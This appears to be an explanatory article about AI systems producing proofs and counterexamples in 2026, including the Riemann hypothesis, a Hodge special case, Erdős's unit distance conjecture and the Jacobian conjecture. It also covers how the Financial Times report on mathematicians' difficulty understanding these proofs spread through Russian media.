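# AI-produced mathematical proofs that mathematicians cannot fully follow: the Financial Times report of November 2026

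## What a proof is, and how one can be checked without being understood

In late November 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had solved long-open problems in mathematics with proofs that researchers struggled to follow. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, said in the article that he did not know whether anyone fully understood one of these proofs, and that this put mathematicians in a strange position. ИноСМИ published the article in Russian translation as *Крик души ученых* (2026).

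A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not yet proved. A theorem is a statement that has a proof, which is an argument that establishes the statement with certainty and is normally written for other mathematicians to read. For example, an odd number times an odd number is always odd. Examples such as 3 × 5 = 15 and 7 × 9 = 63 support this claim, but there are infinitely many pairs of odd numbers, so checking examples one by one can never cover them all. A proof covers every pair at once. An odd number is one more than an even number, so any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their product is 4ab + 2a + 2b + 1, which equals 2(2ab + a + b) + 1. This is also one more than an even number, so it is odd.

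On the other hand, a single case where a general claim fails, called a counterexample, is enough to disprove it. Someone who had looked at 3, 5 and 7 might conjecture that every odd number above 1 is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. The next odd number, 9, is a counterexample because it equals 3 × 3, so the conjecture is false no matter how many other odd numbers are prime.

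### Truth, correctness and understanding

When a reader follows the algebra above and agrees with it, the statement is true, the reader knows that a proof of it is correct, and the reader sees why it holds. These three things usually occur together, but they don't have to, and the theorem about odd numbers is simple enough to show how they can occur separately.

A true statement can have a bad proof. To prove that the product of two odd numbers is odd, beginners often write both numbers as 2a + 1 and then multiply out correctly. Because they used the same letter twice, they have proved only that the square of an odd number is odd. The argument covers 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 but not 3 × 5. The statement they were trying to prove is still true, and a marker in a hurry might well accept the proof.

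Someone can also know that a proof is correct and have little idea why the result holds. Take the theorem that the product of two odd numbers is odd. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and a number is odd exactly when its last digit is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. That leaves 25 pairs of digits to multiply, from 1 × 1 = 1 up to 9 × 9 = 81. All 25 products are odd, so the theorem holds. This is a valid proof, and a computer could check it, as could a child with a multiplication table. The child would then be certain that the theorem is true but have little idea why.

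The reason is easier to see in a picture. The product can be laid out as a rectangle of dots, with an odd number of rows and an odd number of dots in each row. Pairing off the rows leaves one row, and pairing off the dots in that row leaves one dot. Someone who has seen this can extend the idea to threes. If both sides of the rectangle are one more than a multiple of three, grouping in threes also leaves one dot over (4 × 7 = 28, for instance). The table of last digits doesn't help here, because a number's last digit doesn't determine its remainder on division by three. Many mathematicians value this kind of understanding above the result itself. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with the topologist Bill Thurston's remark that clarity and understanding are what mathematics produces.

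### Formal proofs

Published proofs often have gaps, rest on unstated assumptions, and fairly regularly contain small mistakes, as De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Expert readers fill the gaps from what they already know. A formal proof is written in a logical language with every step explicit. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives a definition that goes back about a hundred years to David Hilbert. A proof is a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ, where each statement Aᵢ either is on a predefined list of axioms or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "if Aⱼ then Aᵢ". The sequence proves its last statement. Checking it requires no knowledge of what the statements are about. For each line, the checker looks for it on the list of axioms and, if it is not there, looks for two earlier lines that yield it.

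Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most widely used program for writing and checking formal proofs. A small part of it, the kernel, checks each logical step, so trust in the result depends on the kernel. Mathematicians call turning an ordinary statement or proof into a formal one formalization. They collect the results in Mathlib, a shared library that held more than 210,000 theorems by May 2025, so that new projects do not have to start from the axioms. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. Formal proofs are attractive partly because it matters much less who wrote them. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, says in the same article that Lean will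 certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but mathematicians still have to judge whether a theorem is interesting.

### The four colour theorem

Long before 2026, mathematicians had to decide how to judge proofs that nobody could read in full. The best-known case is the four colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough for any map if regions sharing a stretch of border must have different colours. Francis Guthrie conjectured it in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved the theorem with the help of a computer.

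Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. Certain local arrangements of regions, called reducible, cannot occur in it. The simplest is a region with only three neighbours. If we merge that region into one of its neighbours, the resulting map is smaller, so four colours suffice for it. We can then put the region back and give it a colour that none of its three neighbours has. This colours the original map with four colours, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five. Appel and Haken drew up a list of reducible arrangements and showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. So no such map exists, and four colours are enough for every map.

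The difficulty was the list, which had 1,834 arrangements at first and 1,482 later. Most were far more complicated than a region with three neighbours, and only a computer could realistically go through them all. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, cite 1,200 hours on three machines.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that the Appel–Haken proof was not a proof in the traditional sense. He required, among other things, that a proof be surveyable, meaning that a person can read it through and grasp it as a whole. At the crucial point of this proof, the reader had to accept the outcome of a computer run, which Tymoczko compared to an experiment. Some who accepted the theorem still disliked the argument. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that the answer looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", and one might make roughly the same complaint about the 25 products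 of digits. The philosopher Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader, since nobody rejects a proof because students find it hard. That seems right for long and difficult papers, but it is less convincing for a thousand hours of computation, which no reader could repeat by hand.

A serious error turned up in the part of the proof that people had checked. The computer had handled reducibility. The argument that every candidate map must contain an arrangement on the list filled more than 400 pages of microfiche, and Appel and Haken checked it by hand with help from Haken's daughter. Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, worked through about 40% of that argument for his 1981 master's thesis and found a significant error. Appel and Haken corrected it and several smaller errors in a 1989 book. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders,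 Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof with 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner formalized a proof in Coq, a proof checker older than Lean. Sceptics then had to trust only Coq's kernel instead of the various programs that ran through the cases.

That settled correctness, but every correct proof still uses a computer to check cases that people could not check reliably, as Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*. Their own list of more than 8,200 arrangements is longer than any before it because they prove a stronger result. They show that reducible arrangements, or certain short cycles that serve the same purpose, turn up almost everywhere in a map, which gives a much faster method of colouring it. They wrote the argument for people to read, apart from the running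 of the programs, and they use a computer where the code for a case analysis is easier to understand than the same analysis by hand. This partly answers Tymoczko, because a reader can understand why the cases are enough and what the program does with each of them, and only has to trust the output or run the code again.

### The classification of finite simple groups

The second precedent, the classification of finite simple groups, had a different problem. A group is a collection of transformations in which any two combine to give another in the collection and each can be undone. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the example of the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, somewhat as whole numbers break down into primes, and the classification lists all of these building blocks. The list consists of the cyclic groups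 of prime order, the alternating groups, sixteen infinite families "of Lie type" and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. Much of the work went into proving that the list is complete.

The original proof takes up between 10,000 and 15,000 journal pages, in some 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians. Almost all the articles date from between 1950 and the early 1980s. In principle somebody had checked each article, but nobody could easily take in the whole. Remmert and Waldecker distinguish this from the opacity of a computer calculation, where the individual steps are hidden too. People used the theorem anyway. WMI Magazine (2023) prints a joke in which a professor forbids a doctoral student to use any result whose proof the student does not understand, then drops the subject on learning that the thesis relies on the classification.

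The worry had some substance. Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated the later stages of the work, announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but one large case, the "quasithin" groups, had only a partial, unpublished treatment. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed that gap in 2004 with a proof of 1,221 pages. In the 1980s, Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had begun to rewrite and improve the entire proof and collect it in one place. In *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015), Solomon said the new version would probably fill ten volumes and 6,000 to 7,000 pages. The tenth volume appeared in 2023, and more are still to come. The new version is simpler, and a determined specialist can follow it, but it is still hardly surveyable.

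A computer check came in October 2026. Over 24 days, engineers and mathematicians at the company Axiom directed dozens of AI agents that translated the original proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the kernel checked every logical step. The translation exposed 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the unbalanced group theorem, a technical result that helps to show the list is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem's 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom supplied a new proof, but for forty years the classification had rested on a faulty one, like the beginner's proof that uses the same letter twice. The Lean version removes that kind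 of doubt. It is no easier to read than the articles, and anyone who wants to know why the list ends where it does still has to read the books.

### What was new in 2026

In both of these cases people devised the argument. Appel and Haken knew why a finite list of arrangements would be enough before the computer checked it, and Axiom's agents had decades of group theorists' papers to follow. During 2026 AI systems began to produce the whole argument, including the ideas. In September Tao (2026) published a declaration, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, stated that language models had improved so much within a few months that they were solving major outstanding problems in many fields. De Toffoli and Duede trace the results from the disproof in May of an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős to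 the proof on 20 November of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers.

A proof produced this way may have no human author who can explain the plan, so checking it and understanding it become separate tasks. The two main results in the newspaper's article had reached different stages. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, so a computer can check it whether or not anyone follows it. The proof Kim was talking about, OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry, was still awaiting confirmation at the time of the article, and according to ИноСМИ, OpenAI had not explained clearly and accessibly why it was right.

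## What the Financial Times reported and how the story spread

According to the translation in ИноСМИ, a site owned by the Russian state media group Rossiya Segodnya, the reporter Michael Peel began the article with Kim's research. In October, Kim found that a proof OpenAI had announced directly affected that research. The proof concerned the rational Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a special case of the full Hodge conjecture, and it let Kim drop some complicated technical details.

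A new proof can help in this way because mathematicians often need a statement that nobody has proved yet. They can assume it, but then everything they derive from it is conditional, or they can look for a way around it, which usually takes longer. Once somebody proves the statement, they no longer need to work around it.

Kim could benefit from OpenAI's argument without following it. Mathematicians often cite theorems without having read the proofs, as many users of the classification of finite simple groups do. But they can normally assume that the author understood the proof, and probably a referee or two. Kim was glad to have the problem solved but could not assume that here. If the unconfirmed proof has a mistake, Kim might also have to put the technical details back.

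The Russian versions of Kim's remark differ slightly. In ИноСМИ, Kim does not know whether anyone has understood the proof in full, and calls this a "rather strange" position. In Вести (2026), the news site of the Russian state broadcaster VGTRK, Kim does not know whether anyone understands the proof even today, and calls the position "very strange". ИноСМИ's wording allows that some people understand part of the proof, which would be fairly ordinary for a new and difficult paper. Life.ru (2026), which receives money from Russia's digital development ministry, and RT (2026), a state-funded broadcaster, agree with Вести. But all three outlets print the sentence in the same Russian words and probably took it from a shared translation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent translations would be.

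### Alpöge, Caraiani and the three worries

Kim's proof was one example of a broader pattern that Levent Alpöge described. According to Вести, he remarked on how odd it is that answers in mathematics now often arrive before explanations. He does not seem to have found this discouraging. In ИноСМИ's translation, he recalls working closely with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on the Riemann hypothesis, and says that towards the end the model suddenly became so fast and effective that it seemed to take flight. ИноСМИ adds that the proof was still being checked, although members of the Lean community had already said they were fully confident in it.

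The article also covered the hundreds of papers OpenAI published in October. According to ИноСМИ, experts found impressive results among them, but also papers with errors and papers so convoluted that they were practically impossible to read.

Ana Caraiani, a professor of mathematics at Imperial College London and Kim's supervisor, gave the fullest response. She called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people had built. She wanted mathematicians to celebrate it, but also to insist on human control and understanding as the subject develops. Вести also reports her remark that mathematicians need to know why something is true as well as what is true. She said mathematics was never just about proving results, because mathematicians also build structures and try to understand them, partly to understand the universe.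 Life.ru shortens this to a search for the fundamental laws of the world and omits the building of structures.

These two remarks are more compatible than they may seem. If AI systems can draw on structures that earlier mathematicians understood and passed on, then a proof that nobody understands may deplete that inherited understanding less than it appears to, but it may also add little to it. Everyone can use a new theorem as soon as somebody proves it, but a new way of thinking about a problem becomes available only after somebody has worked it out and explained it.

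Caraiani also worried that AI companies' growing influence on scientific institutions could increase inequality among researchers, according to Вести, Life.ru and RT. Unequal access to the best models is one way this could happen. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) notes that Alpöge used a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released. Caraiani uses a free OpenAI model for researchers to check proofs and obtain standard technical results, according to ИноСМИ. She described her use of AI as very modest. She thinks she should be doing the mathematics herself, and works mostly with her students at a board on the wall.

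Peel described three worries that the new results had raised, and ИноСМИ, Вести and RT all list them. AI might reduce the demand for human mathematicians, it might infringe intellectual property, and it was unclear how useful results would be if nobody fully understood them. The intellectual property dispute is over who owns the ideas behind a proof and who deserves credit for it. Kim's case partly answers the third worry, since the Hodge result simplified Kim's research before anyone could explain it. A reliable answer may be enough for someone who only needs to know that a statement is true, but the Hodge result was not yet known to be reliable, and someone who wants to adapt the method to another problem needs more than the answer.

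The article also included some optimism. Marcus du Sautoy, an Oxford mathematician and professor for the public understanding of science, told a London audience on 26 November that he was delighted by how AI was changing mathematics. According to ИноСМИ, he had worked on one conjecture for forty years and AI had helped him solve it. He said that without AI he would have died not knowing the answer. His experience is a fairly strong argument against the view that an answer is worthless unless people find it unaided, though his long familiarity with the problem presumably made him much better able than most people to understand the solution.

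### The Russian retellings

РБК (2026), a Russian business news outlet, appears to have published the earliest retelling, in its newsfeed at 12:22 Moscow time on 28 November. The newspapers Аргументы и Факты (2026) and Ведомости (2026) ran the story the same day, as did Вести, Life.ru and RT. ИноСМИ published its translation the next morning. The table gives their headlines in English, with Moscow times where the outlets printed them.

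| Outlet | Published | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| РБК (RBC) | 28 November, 12:22 | Mathematicians describe a "strange position" because of AI's solutions |
| Вести (Vesti) | 28 November, 15:41 | Mathematicians failed to understand AI's proofs of the theorems of the century |
| Life.ru | 28 November, 15:45 | There is an answer but no explanation: AI has put mathematicians in an unfamiliar position |
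| RT | 28 November, 16:36 | FT: mathematicians have had difficulty understanding proofs from AI |
| Аргументы и Факты (Argumenty i Fakty) | 28 November | Mathematicians find themselves in a difficult position because of AI |
| Ведомости (Vedomosti) | 28 November | FT: mathematicians cannot explain AI's solution to problems |
| ИноСМИ (InoSMI) | 29 November, 08:34 | A cry from scientists' hearts: neural networks have solved the problems of the century. But nobody understands how |

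The story spread quickly but, as far as the evidence shows, in only one language. News searches in English, Romanian and Chinese found no retellings, even though Caraiani grew up in Romania and won medals for the country at school olympiads.

Most of the headlines are broader than what Kim said. Kim expressed doubt about one proof, of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Вести wrote that mathematicians had failed to understand "the theorems of the century", and ИноСМИ wrote simply that nobody understands. РБК used another headline in its newsfeed, which attributed the "strange position" to solutions to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The seven include the full Hodge conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, but not the special case Kim was discussing. Peel did discuss other AI proofs, and experts had found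 some of OpenAI's October papers close to unreadable, so a headline about AI proofs in general was reasonable. RT's version, in which mathematicians "have had difficulty", is probably the closest to the article.

Some retellings also changed the reason for the awkwardness. Kim was pleased about the solution but uneasy because perhaps nobody understood it. Вести, however, opened by attributing the awkwardness to AI's ability to solve problems that had occupied mathematicians for decades, and Аргументы и Факты summarized the story in much the same way. A reader of these versions might conclude that mathematicians were upset at being beaten.

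Ведомости introduced a different confusion when it wrote that researchers still do not fully understand how the solutions were obtained. This conflates how an AI system found a proof with why the proof works. Mathematicians can understand a colleague's proof without knowing how the colleague came up with it, and a complete record of an AI system's search might still leave readers unable to say what the proof's main idea was. Kim seems to have mentioned the way the problem was solved just before saying that perhaps nobody understood the proof, which may explain the mix-up.

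РБК added that dozens of leading mathematicians had already come out "against AI". This presumably referred to the declaration by 25 Fields medallists that Tao published in September. The medallists objected to the aims and conduct of AI companies, a view a mathematician can hold while using AI every day.

The outlets' ownership does not explain much of this. ИноСМИ and Вести are state-owned and had two of the most dramatic headlines, but RT, which the Russian state also funds, had the mildest. The commercial business publications РБК and Ведомости were not noticeably more careful. The pressure to fit a complicated story into a headline seems a likelier cause.

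The omissions in the shorter versions may matter more. Вести, Life.ru and RT left out du Sautoy's enthusiasm and Caraiani's own use of AI, which made their versions more worried in tone than Peel's article. They also left out the Lean community's confidence in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Life.ru reported that the proof ran to about 17 million lines of code and had not yet won wide acceptance among mathematicians. But a week earlier, on 21 November, the two organizations behind Lean and Mathlib had publicly stated their full confidence in it. Life.ru's readers could easily conclude that the Riemann and Hodge proofs were equally uncertain.

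### Articles that reached a similar conclusion separately

On the same day as the first Russian retellings, the American technology site Futurism published an article with a very similar message about a different subject, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) relied on Alpöge's announcement and social media posts and on the statement from the Lean and Mathlib organizations, not on the Financial Times. The proof was hard to follow because Alpöge had released it as millions of lines of Lean without a paper in ordinary language. Landymore doubted how much mathematicians could learn from long machine-written proofs that they cannot fully understand, a concern close to Peel's third worry.

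De Toffoli and Duede approached the question from philosophy and went further. They argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from, so by their definition the AI "proofs" are not yet proofs. Kim did not claim this, and one can be unsure whether anybody understands a proof and still call it a proof, as most mathematicians did with the four colour theorem.

Later coverage repeated a page count that had already been corrected. On 4 December, Forshaw reported in The Week, a news digest, that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 250,000 pages and that mathematicians were trying to make sense of it. Six days earlier, Landymore had reported that Alpöge admitted the figure was a joke and put the real length at about 60,000 pages. Either length is far more than a person could read in a reasonable time, so the correction makes little difference to the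 argument about understanding.

The unease predated Peel's article. On 25 November the Russian regional site Южный федеральный (2026) passed on an item from the technology site Ferra about AI's successes in mathematics and the threat they might pose to science. The item got some of the history wrong, dating the first breakthrough, on a conjecture of Erdős, to April instead of May. Fortune (2026) had reported a more precise version of the complaint in July, after AI settled the Jacobian conjecture. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago whom Alpöge credits with suggesting that problem, said that current AI models provide the "how" without the "why". Mathew said that one could check that the answer was correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

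## Two AI results that people could follow: the unit distance problem and the Jacobian conjecture

AI systems produced counterexamples to two conjectures that had each stood for at least eighty years, and people now understand both counterexamples fairly well. Mathew soon got a story about the first, the Jacobian conjecture. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported his remark shortly after noon in New York on 21 July, and soon after five that afternoon Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, posted an explanation of where the counterexample comes from. The second was a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Two months earlier, mathematicians had taken apart the AI's counterexample to it and rewritten the proof in a few pages.

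### Erdős's question

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* introduces the problem with nine dots, which give eight such pairs when placed in a row at spacing 1. A three-by-three grid gives twelve, six horizontal and six vertical. In general, a row gives n − 1 pairs and a large square grid gives about 2n, because nearly every point has one neighbour to its right and one above it.

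A grid can give even more pairs if we use longer distances. On a large chessboard, a knight in the middle can reach eight squares, all at distance √5. If we shrink the board until √5 becomes 1, each point has eight partners instead of four, which makes about 4n pairs. Distance √65 gives each point 16 partners, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

The extra partners come from factorization. The grid point with coordinates a and b corresponds to the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Mathematicians call such numbers Gaussian integers. Some ordinary primes split into two factors among them, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from the origin. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each further prime that splits doubles the number of choices, so the distance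 √1105, where 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17, gives 32 partners. But each new prime also makes the distance longer, so the grid must be larger, and the primes keep growing.

Erdős showed that this trade-off gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. Because log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent falls towards 1. He conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. For any fixed exponent above 1, even 1.001, the number of pairs would eventually fall below n to that power. He also noted that two circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points, so two points can share at most two partners, which limits the number of pairs to roughly n^(3/2). Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the limit to roughly n^(4/3) in 1984, and nobody has improved that exponent since.

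### One prompt

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. On 16 April, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, had put this one on a list of the ten best still open. Bloom recalls this in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by nine mathematicians from outside the company.

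The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* includes the whole prompt, which an AI system wrote. The prompt contained the problem and instructions to prove or disprove it, with partial progress ruled out and no hint about which answer was right. The model replied with about three pages of dense argument. People at the company began to read the reply closely only after an automated grader had rated it very likely correct. They rewrote it with AI assistance and sent a draft to outside mathematicians, who checked the proof in the conventional way, by reading it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was quickly convinced.

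### How the counterexample works

The model kept Erdős's idea of multiplying factors but changed the number system. A number field is a system of numbers made by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions. Its degree is the number of independent parts in a typical number in the field. The field containing the Gaussian integers has degree 2, because a + bi has two parts. The model used fields of degree 2f, with f as large as we like, in which a suitable prime splits into f pairs of factors instead of one. If t primes split this way, there are tf pairs, and choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^(tf) products. Erdős needed ever larger primes to get more choices, but the model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the field.

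The factors, however, are usually not numbers. In larger fields, a number may factor into primes in several different ways, so mathematicians instead factor ideals, which are sets of numbers that can themselves be multiplied and split into primes in only one way. The ideals of a field fall into a finite number of classes, h, and dividing one ideal by another in the same class gives something that corresponds to an actual number. There are 2^(tf) products and only h classes, so some class must contain at least 2^(tf)/h products. Dividing every product in that class by a fixed one of them gives many actual numbers.

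We then divide each of these numbers by its complex conjugate, which is the same number with −i in place of i. Each quotient lies at distance 1 from zero. With Gaussian integers, for example, (2 + i)/(2 − i) equals (3 + 4i)/5, which is at distance 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². These quotients are the steps from a point to its partners.

The points come from a grid in 2f dimensions. A number such as 1 + √2 has a second version, 1 − √2, which uses the other square root of 2. Similarly, each number in the model's fields has f essentially different versions, each of which is a point in the plane. Recording all f versions together turns the field's counterpart of the whole numbers into a grid in 2f dimensions. The model used a finer copy of this grid so that it also contains the steps. The construction keeps only the grid points whose versions all lie inside a disc of fixed radius, and plots the first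 version of each in the plane. No two grid points land on the same spot. A step has length 1 in every version, so two grid points that differ by a step end up exactly 1 apart.

OpenAI finally shows that the flattened set has n ≤ e^(Bf) points and that its points have on average at least e^(γf/2) partners each, where B and γ are positive and do not depend on f. Since n ≤ e^(Bf), the average number of partners is at least n^(γ/2B), a fixed power of n. This gives at least ½n^(1 + γ/2B) pairs for infinitely many values of n, so the conjecture is false.

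This requires infinitely many suitable fields. The same t primes must split completely as f grows, and h must stay below H^f for some fixed H smaller than 2^t. Otherwise there could be as many classes as choices. The model got its fields from Golod–Shafarevich theory, a standard tool in algebraic number theory for building infinite towers of fields, each inside the next. The symmetries of the whole tower form a group. If this group has d generators (symmetries from which all the others can be built) and at most d²/4 relations between them, the group is infinite, and so is the tower. Forcing a prime to split adds three relations, so t can grow like d² while the tower stays infinite. The logarithm of H grows only slightly faster than d, so 2^t is much larger than H when d is large.

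### Why nobody had found it

None of the ingredients was new. Alon and colleagues trace the class-counting step and the towers to earlier work on other problems. In the same paper, Will Sawin, a Princeton number theorist, explains why experts could still have come close to the result and given up. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one other number field and let the grid grow. Sawin shows that this gives Erdős's bound again, whichever field one picks, so someone who tried it would see no sign that changing the field helps. The bound improves only if the disc stays the same size while the degree of the field increases.

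Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that takes a great deal of time and often doesn't work out. Most people had not got that far, because they believed the conjecture. Arul Shankar read the model's working notes and found that a large majority of its attempts were to build a counterexample. According to one passage in the notes, the best arrangements might need algebraic numbers of enormous degree, so "Number fields deserve a closer look."

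Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the experts who studied the AI proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same amount of time looking for one. But without the model's claim, nobody would have had a reason to bring them together. Her view seems plausible, although it is easy to think so once the answer is known, and Tsimerman warns against calling a finished proof obvious.

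Nearly all the mathematicians thought the result was important. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. Gowers had spent an evening mistakenly believing that AI had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, since a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. Bloom was more reserved, and gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether geometers now understand their subject better. The result shows how much number theory can contribute to such problems, but it provides none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture might have brought.

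### Sawin's improvement

The original proof established that some exponent above 1 works but did not give its value. The companion paper simplifies the argument and makes the exponent explicit. At Sawin's suggestion, it replaces the many splitting primes with very high powers of a single one. In the worked example, that prime is 101 and the exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture, but for the extra factor to double, n would have to grow by a factor with about 5 × 10³⁶ digits.

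Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, raised the exponent to 1.014. With that exponent, n has to grow by a factor of only around 10²¹ for the extra factor to double. OpenAI's announcement had already mentioned the improvement as forthcoming. Sawin kept the plan of OpenAI's proof and tightened each stage. For example, the model had counted all the classes of ideals in the field, while Sawin counted only the smaller part that matters for the steps, so fewer choices were wasted. The model had also required its primes to split as far as possible. Sawin let some split less far, which makes it much easier to keep the tower infinite. The paper is about as long as OpenAI's.

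By about 25 May, the best entry in *Erdős unit distance exponent*, an online table of records, was 1.0358, from a contributor named Naslund who worked with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The table marks that entry as unverified. Sawin also worked out that this kind of argument cannot get past about 1.243, so closing the gap to 4/3 will take a different kind. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove the real-number version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture, which concerns how slowly the sums and products of a set of numbers can both grow. The version for whole numbers remains open.

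### The Jacobian conjecture

The second result takes far less work to check. It concerns polynomial maps, which take in a list of numbers and return another list using only addition and multiplication. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) sends (2, 1) to (2, 5). We can always undo this map by subtracting the square of the first number from the second. But the map that sends x to x² cannot be undone, because it sends both 3 and −3 to 9.

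In three dimensions, the size of the Jacobian determinant at a point is the factor by which a map multiplies the volume of a very small region around that point. If the determinant is zero, the map flattens the region to first order. If it is not zero, the map is locally invertible, meaning that no two points in a small enough neighbourhood go to the same place, so we can undo the map there. Global invertibility is the stronger property that no two points anywhere go to the same place.

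A spiral staircase shows the difference. Nearby steps appear in different places on a floor plan, so a person's position on the plan identifies their step if we know roughly how far up the stairs they are. But a step one full turn higher has the same position on the plan. The map from staircase to plan is therefore locally but not globally invertible.

The conjecture was that, unlike the staircase, a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere has an inverse that is also a polynomial map. This is easy to prove with one variable, because the only polynomials with a constant non-zero slope have the form ax + b. Ludwig Kraus proposed a version in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller gave the conjecture its current form in 1939. Stephen Smale put it on a 1998 list of 18 major problems for the coming century, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old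 Mathematical Idea*.

Alpöge announced the counterexample on X on 19 July 2026, during the World Cup final, after working with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Some sources give the date as 20 July, which is the date stamped on the post. The map sends (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

- first: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- second: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

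Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. This is easy to see at the origin, where products of small numbers are negligible and the map is approximately (z, y, 2x). Checking it elsewhere takes a page of routine algebra or a moment on a computer. So the map satisfies Keller's condition, and the only remaining question is whether it sends two different points to the same place.

They do. Start with (0, 0, −1/4). Here xy = 0, so the first coordinate is 1 × (−1/4) + 0 = −1/4, and the other two are 0 because every term in them contains x or y. Now take (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy = −1/2, and 4 + 3xy is also −1/2. The coordinates are:

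- first: (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- second: −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- third: 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Both points go to (−1/4, 0, 0). A third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), goes there too, because changing the signs of x and y keeps the first coordinate of the output the same and reverses the signs of the other two, which are zero. An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three points, so the map has no inverse, polynomial or otherwise.

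Anyone comfortable with fractions can repeat this. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg that the result had already been checked in Lean, a proof checker, when he woke up the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map in another proof checker, Isabelle, on 20 July. The counterexample also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, because we can add variables that the map leaves unchanged. The conjecture is still open for two variables.

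Aaron Lou, a researcher at OpenAI, said that an internal version of the company's Codex model had independently found essentially the same counterexample as Alpöge's, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. That two companies' systems found the same map suggests that it may be a fairly natural object, though the formula gives little sign of that.

### Where the map comes from

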